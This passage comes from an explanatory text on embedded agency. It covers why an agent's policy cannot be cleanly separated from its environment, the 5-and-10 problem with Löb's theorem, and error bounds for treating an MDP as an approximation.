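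If heat from the machine damages the operator's computer, which runs the policy π, then the machine's state changes the policy, and π can't be a fixed rule outside the transition function T. We could add the computer to the state, but if its physics determines every choice, the model becomes a Markov chain, which we can't use to compare choices.

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare a person playing a video game, who can treat the game as a function from button presses to results, with an agent inside the world it is trying to change. The agent's choice is part of that world. If the agent knows that it won't take an action, calculating what would follow from that action means dividing by zero, as with the machine that nobody ever serviced. The world may also contain copies of the agent that make the same choice it does, like the predictor's copy in the box problem.

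Reasoning by logical proof doesn't remove the difficulty. In one example, an agent can take 5 or 10 dollars and searches for proofs about the result of each choice. If it found a proof of the statement "taking 5 gives 5, and taking 10 gives 0", it would take the 5. That would make the statement true, because logic counts any claim of the form "if the agent takes 10, then …" as true when the agent doesn't take 10. By Löb's theorem, a statement can be proved if one can prove that a proof of it would make it true. With enough time, the agent therefore finds the proof and takes the 5. An MDP avoids this problem because its reward table lists 10 for taking the 10, whether or not the agent does so.

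Frameworks for embedded agents are still incomplete. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, agree that Orseau and Ring's framework fits the real world better. But they show that an agent that reasons about its future versions can put off an important task forever if it trusts those versions in the wrong way. Most theory still keeps the agent outside the environment. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes even AIXI, a theoretical standard for general intelligence, as having a policy that nothing in the environment can overwrite.

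One can still use an MDP by treating the separation between policy and model as an approximation and checking whether it leads to good decisions. Suppose the environment's response to the policy changes each average reward by at most δ and does not change T. With γ = 0.8, each value is off by at most 5δ. From a worn machine, "service when worn" is worth 20 more than "keep running". Errors in the two values can reduce that gap by at most 10δ, so "service when worn" remains better for any δ below 2. In the box problem, by contrast, the policy can change the payoff of each action by 1,000,000, while the two actions differ by only 1,000. Bell and colleagues expect most real problems to lie between these extremes. For instance, most of what surrounds a self-driving car responds only to the car's actions.
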